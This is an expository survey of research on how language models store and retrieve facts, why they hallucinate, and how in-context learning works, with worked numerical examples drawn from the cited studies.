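Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later paper in the same series, measured, in bits, how much factual knowledge a network can store. Picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits and one of 67,200 dates of birth about 16. The five independent facts about a person come to roughly 47 bits. They trained models on up to 20 million people and used each model's remaining errors to calculate how much it must have stored. The maximum was about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of model sizes and designs.

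The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach a capacity of 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, capacity was 1 bit per weight. When worthless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker similar to a website's name to the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That would hold the facts about some 300 million of the invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity exceeds all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, though their figure for the textbooks is necessarily rough.

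Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048, so that every token carried 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They defined the amount memorised as

memorised bits = H(x) − (−log₂ p(x)),

where H(x) is the information in the strings x, and the term in brackets is the number of bits needed to write them down with the trained model's help. If the model gives the right next token a probability of one half, a single bit is enough to specify it, so the model already holds the other 10. As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off.

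The two figures measure different things. The figure of 3.6 counts every bit a model memorizes from random strings, which it only has to continue. In the biography tests, a model must also use weights to learn English and link each fact to a name, but the figure of 2 counts only the facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, describes 3.6 as a refinement of 2, but a higher count on random strings doesn't show that the count for facts was too low.

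*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. The number of bits stored per weight evidently depends on what the network has to store.

Even at the highest figure, a language model is too small to hold a copy of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to improve at predicting text they hadn't seen. So the statistical summary of language use that Pei Wang describes can't be mainly a store of phrases, though it could still be a poor summary.

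### Facts that run in one direction

The one-way storage that Meng and colleagues found when editing GPT-2 XL also appears in ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. All paraphrases of a fact used the same order, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

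| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

In the reverse direction, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not even partly learned it. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This test is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

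Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how models are trained. When a description follows a name in the training text, training adjusts the model's weights to make that description more probable after that name. This step doesn't require predicting the name from the description, so the reverse link gets no stronger. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this account with a controlled study in which the failure came from word order, not from difficulty with inverse relations such as parent and child. Models trained on both orders did almost equally well in each.

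When "A is B" was in its prompt, however, GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A". Attention can match the description in the question to the same description earlier in the text and retrieve the name beside it, whichever comes first. So the model can make the inference, but training on "A is B" doesn't also store "B is A".

More training text helps less than one might expect, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on text with its word order reversed and names kept intact, and the models did far better on reversal tests. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-weight model's score from near zero to 50 per cent by changing the training data, which counts against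 the view that the limit is fundamental. But a model that answers in both directions may store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined two training methods that reduce the problem, and their measurements were consistent with this.

### Two facts learned apart

A person who knows that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, can say where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, hundreds of invented pairs of facts like these, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. They also included worked two-step questions about other people, so that the models could learn the format. The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered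 new two-step questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues conjectured that the models fail because training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches them to produce "Hay" as an output, in a form that the next look-up can't use as an input. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it back as ordinary text. Layer order could also cause the failure, because a network that stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage finds "Hay" too late to look up the town. But the models still failed when the researchers forced the facts into the right order.

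Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar idea in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on a new fact, such as a person's change of citizenship, the models could state it almost every time but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of two-step questions that depended on it. Shi then replaced the internal activity at the intermediate step with the model's own representation of the new country. In one model this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, so the second step still worked when it received the right input. A training method that directly produces this representation raised accuracy to 62–71 per cent, higher than the models' accuracy on facts they already had.

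Balesni and colleagues also found conditions under which models succeeded without writing out intermediate steps. Models scored above zero when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document, though training on a shared document may have taught them a direct link from Russ to the town. Llama 3 8B provided stronger evidence by answering about 20 per cent of two-step questions that required one invented fact and one it knew from pretraining. No document could have contained those answers, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

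Larger and newer models do this much more often. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-step and 34 per cent of three-step questions right, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The ability seems to develop late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), another part of the series, only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50 per cent on a simple two-step test. Most of their advantage over guessing vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard transformer trained on an invented corpus answered almost no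 two-step questions whose intermediate link had not appeared in two-step questions during training.

### What reasoning before the answer recovers

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied the distinction between storing and retrieving facts to commercial models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could usually supply the missing name or date when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction.

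GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. From the most visited Wikipedia pages to the least visited, the share of facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored fell from 99.5 to 94.5 per cent, while the share of those stored facts it could recall directly fell from 84.6 to 63.3 per cent. The Wikipedia test can't establish what these models saw in training, but the pattern resembles the one Allen-Zhu and Li produced deliberately.

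The reversal curse had also shrunk but not disappeared. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74 per cent in reverse. When models could choose from a list, they did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. But a list that includes "Oasis" lets the model start from the band and check where it first played, which needs only the forward link. The result therefore doesn't establish that the association runs both ways, although Calderon and colleagues take it as evidence that it does.

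Reasoning before answering narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Models trained to reason used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model recall what it has already stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning helps models answer questions that have no steps to work through, because writing down related facts can lead a model to the right answer. But when the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is also more likely to be false.

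### Good predictions from a poor map

Knowledge also includes how facts fit together. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan (4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets). The models almost always produced a legal next turn and often found the shortest route.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board, because a program can usually make them without doing so. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. They therefore tested models on longer sequences, including street routes. A model that tracks location should allow the same onward journeys after two routes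 to the same intersection, and different ones after routes to different intersections. The models often failed these tests. A map reconstructed from their output contained impossible streets and flyovers, and their performance broke down when the researchers forced detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal representations of one of these models and reached a different conclusion. They found accurate representations of almost every intersection and evidence that the model also represented the streets between them. When they changed the model's representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, it chose the turn that led from there to the destination. On unusually long journeys, however, the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered, so the model sometimes chose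 a turn that was legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure.

This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer a bad map from bad directions, at least for the model trained on random routes. A model with an accurate map can still give bad directions if it loses track of its position. The model's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the test with 48 layers instead of 12 and found substantial gains, though it also changed the journeys so that they didn't require longer planning than those in training.

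*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether a model trained on planetary orbits would apply Newton's law of gravitation. Orbits follow from this law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately. The researchers then examined how it used a small amount of new information to predict the forces acting on the planets. These predictions showed no tendency towards Newton's law, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. Accurate prediction of orbits doesn't require the law, as astronomers showed before Newton. Beckmann and colleagues' defence of the taxi model doesn't apply here, because this model failed to put what it had learned to a new use.

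These small models were trained only on turns or orbits, whereas a frontier model's training data includes atlases and physics textbooks. Their failures therefore don't show that a frontier model has no usable grasp of geography or gravity. Balesni and colleagues similarly warn that artificial training may have caused their own negative results. When researchers have tested large models for a weakness found in small experiments, they have usually found a milder form of it. GPT-5 still does worse on reverse questions, and Gemini 3 Pro still misses many two-step questions when it can't write out the intermediate steps. The small studies are thus more useful for predicting what kinds of mistakes large models will make than how often they will make them.

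### Why models state falsehoods

When a model can't recall a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer, called a hallucination, instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to pretraining and to how developers test models.

The first is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Statisticians use the share of items seen only once to estimate how often further items will be new. Here it suggests that about a fifth of further statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A pretrained model that imitates the text well will produce such statements too, and nearly all the dates will be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore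 be at least about 20 per cent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a lower bound of this kind, which holds even under ideal conditions.

The bound applies to a model that always names a date. Answering "I don't know" avoids the error, but most tests discourage it. If only right answers earn a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of existing tests. If a wrong answer lost nine points, for instance, guessing would score p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9.

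For such scoring to work, a model needs some indication of how likely it is to be right, which pretraining can supply. A model that has learned a person's birthday should put most of its probability on one date, while one that hasn't should spread it over many. But the software picks a single date either way, and the reader sees it stated with the same confidence.

Even a reliable signal of this kind would indicate only what a model can recall at that moment. GPT-4 might correctly report that it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, even though it could name Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. To determine that it should keep searching, it would need some sign that the missing fact was stored. Calderon and colleagues point out that models still have to learn when direct recall is not enough.

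## In-context learning: theory and small trained models

A language model can often do more with a sentence in its context than with the same sentence in its training data. GPT-4, for example, inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in its context. A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model continues with "dog". The model does this without being told to translate and without any change to its weights.

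As in the original GPT-3 experiments, the examples may only have helped the model recognise a task from its training. If a rule were not in its training, the model would have to find it from the examples alone. Harrison ruled out learning in ChatGPT because its network is static. Whether a static network can find a new rule is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have studied it mostly in networks far smaller and simpler than ChatGPT's.

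### Inferring which task is meant

Most documents keep to a theme. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so a model can predict it better after working out that it is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning is a by-product of this skill. They call the hidden theme or format of a text its concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". On their account, it has inferred that the text pairs names with nationalities. In symbols,

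p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model could have picked up in pretraining. Each concept supports its own prediction, and each prediction counts in proportion to how probable the prompt makes that concept.

Suppose there are only two concepts, equally probable at first. In one, a nationality follows each name 80 per cent of the time. In the other, which mostly gives occupations, a nationality follows 20 per cent of the time. "German" makes the nationality concept four times as probable as the other. "Indian" multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. When the model reaches Curie, its prediction is close to what the nationality concept alone would give.

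Such a prompt is an odd text, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one with enough examples, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that this text included the prompt's concept.

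They then tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, which a program generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the prompt included more or longer examples. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples didn't help. Larger models were also more accurate. In one comparison, accuracy was 60 per cent with 4 layers, 81 per cent with 12 and 85 per cent with 16, although the two larger models predicted ordinary documents equally well. An older type of network without attention scored 96 per cent, so transformers were not essential.

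However, in-context learning failed when prompts came from concepts absent from the training documents. These models could select a known task but not learn a new one. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses a known disease learns about the patient without learning any new medicine.

Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, argue that it is hard to verify that a real model has learned its training text almost perfectly, so they analyse pretraining itself instead of assuming that it succeeds. They agree that examples help by making the intended task less ambiguous. But they criticise an earlier theory for implying that examples always help, which often contradicts what researchers observe. They say the theory makes this mistake because it ignores how much more common some tasks are than others.

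There is also evidence that large models are not strictly Bayesian. If the examples come in no particular order, a Bayesian's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more example, weighted by the probability of each possible example. Otherwise it could foresee which way its prediction would move on average, and should have moved it already. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property. The formula above may therefore roughly match a model's predictions without describing how the model computes them.

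### Running a learning algorithm inside the network

Garg and colleagues used linear regression, a standard problem in statistics, to test whether a transformer can learn a rule it has never seen. Each example pairs an input x with an output y = wx, and the learner has to find w. In the simplest case, x and w are single numbers and w is the slope of a line, but in the experiment each was a list of 20 numbers.

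They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, without any text. Each training sequence was a series of examples generated with a new random w, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it. They then tested it on values of w it had not seen. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The standard method, least squares, chooses the w with the smallest total squared error and needs 20 examples to reach zero error.

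The network must have been computing w, or something equivalent, from the examples, because recalling the nearest rule from training could not explain its accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training rules would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well as the original, although its best match would leave an error of 0.5.

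*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way transformers could learn in context. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in training, finds how the error changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The paper showed that one attention layer can produce the prediction that would result from one such step, without changing any of the network's own weights.

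Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule y = 2x, and ask for the output at x = 3. Suppose a learner starts with w = 0 and uses a step size of 0.1. Its error is

L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²].

At w = 0, this error changes with w at a rate of (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. The step therefore takes w to 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.0, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to the right answer.

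Now give the same numbers to a layer of linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the operation which turns relevance scores into shares of a total. The layer scores each example by multiplying its input by the new input, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It multiplies these scores by the examples' outputs, adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scales the total by 0.1. The answer is again 3.0. The two calculations agree because they are the same sum with the brackets in different places:

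0.1 × (1·2 + 2·4) × 3 = 0.1 × [(1·3)·2 + (2·3)·4].

On the left, the learner finds a slope from the examples and applies it. On the right, attention compares the new input with each example without explicitly computing the slope. The layer's fixed weights set the step size and the pattern of multiplication, while the examples come from the context. A second layer can take a second step, which would bring w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

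This shows what an attention layer could do, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained single linear attention layers on regression problems with ten-number inputs. After a correction for scale, the trained weights nearly matched the ones they had derived by hand, and a layer with weights halfway between the two sets performed equally well. When the inputs were larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is good evidence that they use the same method, because many different methods could give similar answers on familiar problems.

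Trained models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because they also transformed the inputs between steps. The match with gradient descent was worse in models with the full form of attention that language models use. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) also found that one linear layer reached the same error as one gradient step, but that deeper networks were difficult to interpret as running an optimisation method. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a one-layer model learns to perform a gradient step if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not learn plain gradient descent.

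*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm that best describes a network's in-context learning depends on the network's size. In regression tests, the predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Models with eight or more layers matched least squares itself. When the researchers added random noise to the outputs, the large model behaved like ridge regression, and the penalty that fitted it best was the one Bayesian statistics prescribes for that amount of noise.

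The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are therefore compatible. Bayesian theory specifies the best prediction given the examples and prior information, and ridge regression is one way to compute it. Akyürek and colleagues also found traces of such a computation inside the network. A probe of the activity at around layer 12 could recover the least-squares estimate of w, and a probe at around layer 7 could recover a quantity needed to calculate it. As with Llama-2's map, probing can't show that the network uses either quantity.

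Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how we define the word. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that an in-context learner looks from the outside just like an ordinary learning algorithm, because it takes in a set of examples and returns predictions for new cases. If least squares learns a line from data, then so does Garg and colleagues' transformer. The transformer learned how to fit lines during training, and it uses this skill on each new prompt.

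### How many tasks a model needs to have seen

The models of Xie and colleagues could only recognise familiar tasks, while those of Garg and colleagues solved unfamiliar ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found both behaviours in one design by varying the number of different rules used in training (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). They used regression with eight-number inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt, and random noise in the outputs.

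They compared their transformers with two ideal methods. One assumes that the right rule is among those in the training data and averages those rules, giving more weight to those that better fit the prompt. The other is ridge regression, which allows for any rule. To see the difference in the earlier example, suppose a model has trained on only two slopes, −1 and 3, and is then given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4).

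| Method | Slope it arrives at | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Averaging the known slopes, −1 and 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Ridge regression | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Least squares | 2.0 | 6.0 |

At the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, the slope of 3 fits these examples so much better than −1 that it gets nearly all the probability. More examples of y = 2x would not help, because 2 is not on the list. Ridge regression comes close to 2 after two examples and would come closer with more.

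Transformers trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the method restricted to known rules and did badly on new ones. With more training rules, they behaved more like ridge regression and began to solve new problems. The decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Further training on the same rules made a model rely more on the rules it knew if it had fewer than this, but brought it closer to ridge regression if it had more.

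This is surprising because every training problem used a rule from the list, so the known-rules method would always have had the lowest error in training. Above the threshold, models scored slightly below the best possible on their training problems but could also solve problems that used other rules. Adding layers or widening the network raised the threshold, while a penalty on large weights lowered it. This would make sense if a network learns the general method when storing a long list of separate rules would take too much of its capacity.

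The threshold varies with the model and the set-up. It was near 3,000 rules for a smaller model in the same study, and 10,000 were enough in the different set-up of Garg and colleagues. The result explains why Xie and colleagues' models, with five concepts, might fail where others succeeded, although their artificial documents were very different data. It also means that there is no single answer to whether transformers learn new tasks in context, even for one network design. For a chatbot, the answer would depend on the variety of tasks implicit in its pretraining text, which nobody knows how to count.

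### Context as a temporary change of weights

A third account applies to text of any kind. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's weights.

The first step of a block's perceptron is to multiply attention's output by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be attention's output for the current token when the context is absent, and let a′ be its output when the context is present. The perceptron would normally compute Wa′. It would get the same result from a, without the context, if its weights were W + ΔW, where

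ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and the fraction cancels. Adding Wa then gives Wa′, as required. ΔW is the smallest change to W that achieves this. A full transformer block also needs a matching change to one of its constant terms. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the version with the context and the version with changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

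ΔW has the same rank-one form as the edit Meng and colleagues used to change the profession a model gave for Pierre Curie. Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits intervene on the mechanism by which a model adapts to its context. But Meng and colleagues changed the stored weights, and the edit remained for every later question about Curie. When a chatbot runs, ΔW is never calculated and the stored weights remain W. Because a and a′ depend on the current token, the equivalent change also differs from token to token.

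The formula doesn't show that the model has learned, even though the context has the same effect as a change of weights. A pocket calculator set to double its input turns 3 into 6 and 4.5 into 9. The second result could also be described as the calculator still receiving 3 but having changed its multiplier from 2 to 3. The formula gives exactly this change, 2 × (4.5 − 3) × 3 / 3² = 1, although the calculator hasn't learned to triple.

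Dherin and colleagues acknowledge how general their result is. It holds for any prompt, including one with no task in it, and for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. They also show that the weight changes produced by successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they note that any series of additions to a set of weights can be written this way. Because their result holds whether or not a system has learned anything, it is not evidence that the system has learned.

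The change counts as learning only if it also makes the model better at something. Dherin and colleagues tested this separately. They gave a transformer trained on regression a series of examples in its context, and compared the implied weight changes with those from fine-tuning the perceptron on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new inputs at a similar rate, and they changed the weights in similar directions. This is evidence of learning, but it comes from an experiment on a model trained for the task, not from the identity, which would hold even if the examples had made the predictions worse.

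They also tried to replace the token-by-token weight changes with a single fixed one. In a one-layer regression model, they fitted this fixed change to the effects of a context on up to 100 inputs. The more inputs they used, the better it reproduced the context's effect on other inputs. This is closer to what people usually mean by learning, because the change would remain after the examples were removed. But somebody has to compute and store the fixed change, which an ordinary chatbot does not do during a conversation.

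However, the identity weakens Harrison's argument from fixed weights, because someone who saw only a model's replies during a conversation could not tell whether its weights or its context had changed.

### Memory on two timescales

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats context and weights as two versions of the same thing. Its basic idea is an associative memory, which links keys to values as Geva and colleagues' feed-forward layers do. In the regression example, linear attention builds such a memory as it processes the examples. After the pair (1, 2), the running total of input times output is 2. After (2, 4), it is 2 + 8 = 10. For the new input, 3, the layer then retrieves 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3.0. The total changes with every example, while the layer's weights stay the same.

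On this view, a model and its training form a set of nested learning processes, each compressing its own stream of information at its own speed. Pretraining is the slow outer process, which Behrouz and colleagues describe as a kind of in-context learning with the entire training set as context. Attention is the fast inner process. In a trained transformer, they assign attention an infinite update frequency, because it responds afresh to every token, and the perceptrons a frequency of zero.

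This makes it natural to call both processes learning, and it replaces a dispute over the word with measurable questions about how quickly each part changes and how long the change lasts. But calling both processes learning is still a choice of definition. Behrouz and colleagues do not think that attention makes up for fixed weights. They compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The context never alters the perceptrons, so a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its current context. Their remedy is a network with parts that update at intermediate speeds, so that weights can change after training.

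### From regression to ChatGPT

Garg and colleagues trained their model only on sequences that each listed examples of one hidden rule, so it could reduce its error only by learning from the examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that results from models trained specifically to learn in context do not carry over to models pretrained on ordinary text. Jiao and colleagues similarly criticize the gradient-descent studies because real pretraining text is not arranged to teach in-context learning. Raventós and colleagues themselves note that large text collections contain very few passages laid out as worked examples.

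Other differences support the objection. Gan and colleagues list in-context learning among the phenomena that do not appear in smaller language models, whereas a regression model needs only a few million weights to learn in context, so the two may not be the same ability. A language model that ran exactly one gradient step on its examples would also be unaffected by their order, because the step adds up their contributions. Yet Xie and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-3's accuracy depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, and changing the order altered their own small models' accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

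Von Oswald and colleagues expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and thought there might be many ways for a network to learn in context. Their basic construction needs each input and its output to arrive together as one token, whereas in ordinary text they are separate. In a two-layer model with separate tokens, the first layer appeared to learn to copy each output next to its input before the second took the gradient step. This resembles the copying done by induction heads, which researchers have found in language models.

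The regression studies still refute the claim that a network with fixed weights cannot learn, because one counterexample is enough. Garg and colleagues' transformer works out rules it has not seen before and applies them to new inputs, without any change to its weights. If ChatGPT does not learn within a conversation, the reason must be something other than its fixed weights.

According to the theory, this learning lasts only while the examples are in the context. Without them, the running total in linear attention is zero, and in Dherin and colleagues' formula a′ equals a, so ΔW is also zero. Maria's correction therefore has no effect on a new conversation with the same model unless software copies it into the context.

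Theory can't determine how ChatGPT uses Maria's correction while it is in the context. The model may infer that it is continuing the kind of conversation in which the user turns out to be right, or it may copy "1913" from one place to another. Either process would produce the right date without requiring the model to find a rule. In a harder test, Maria could give it two old shelf marks from the town archive, with the year each one stands for, and ask it to decode a third. Even then, a correct answer could come from a similar numbering system in the pretraining text. To tell whether a full-size model has learned from its examples, researchers need tasks that its pretraining cannot have covered, or familiar tasks with the labels changed so that relying on pretraining leads to the wrong answer.

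## In-context learning: experiments on full-size language models

In-context learning became famous in 2020, when Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested the model, which has 175 billion weights, on many tasks and varied the number of worked examples before each question. In one task, GPT-3 had to restore words with a random space or punctuation mark between the letters, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" becomes "succession". It restored 8.3 per cent of the words with an instruction alone, 45.4 per cent after one example and 67.2 per cent after a longer list of examples.

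Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 appeared to learn this task from the prompt, because such an artificial exercise was unlikely to occur in its training text, though they couldn't be certain. In a similar task, where the letters of each word were reversed, GPT-3 got fewer than 1 per cent right however many examples it had. In other tasks, some of the benefit of examples may have come from clarifying the instruction, because GPT-3 predated the training that makes chatbots good at following instructions.

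### Random labels and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min, Xinxi Lyu and colleagues tested what the examples in a prompt contribute. A typical prompt for sorting film reviews pairs each sample review with the label "positive" or "negative". They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that someone who had to learn the task from the examples would learn nothing useful. Yet across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy mostly fell by no more than 5 percentage points and stayed above what the models achieved without examples. Using unrelated English words as labels, or sample texts of a different kind, lowered accuracy more. The models could already tell praise from complaint, and the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to set them out.

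A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples, so that favourable reviews were labelled negative and hostile ones positive. They scored answers against the reviews' true sentiment, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50 per cent. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, they reported that small models largely ignored the reversal, while the largest models scored far below 50 per cent. Larger models were also better at using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Training models to follow instructions made them better at using arbitrary labels, but increased their reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

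The two studies are compatible because flipped labels follow a rule and random labels don't. Suppose each example doubles the odds of whichever reading of the labels it supports. Of 16 random labels, about eight will support the ordinary meaning of "positive" and about eight the reversed meaning. Their effects cancel, and the model relies on its training. But 16 flipped labels all favour the reversed meaning and multiply its odds by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which can outweigh a strong expectation from training. A model that combined its training with the examples in this way, roughly as the Bayesian theory of in-context learning proposes, would behave as both studies found. Min and colleagues established that models often don't need the labels to do a familiar task, and Wei and colleagues that large models can use labels that conflict with training.

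Reversing two familiar labels is a simple rule. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter tested harder ones with nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of symbols contains an even number of a particular symbol. A program can generate unlimited new strings for these tasks and mark every answer exactly. De Wynter collected about 1.89 million predictions from each of four models. He varied the number of examples and the prompt's style and wording, and sometimes replaced the instructions with meaningless words. He also tested the models on strings generated differently from the examples.

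With enough examples, the wording of the prompt and the choice of model mattered little. But accuracy fell when the test strings were unlike the examples, especially if the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense and works well, but generalises only to a limited extent to unseen tasks. In his view, the models pick up regularities in the prompt, which may not be the rule that generated the answers.

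### How examples in a prompt affect the answer

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move different information between positions in the text. The best-known type is the induction head, which continues a sequence by copying what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* in 2022.

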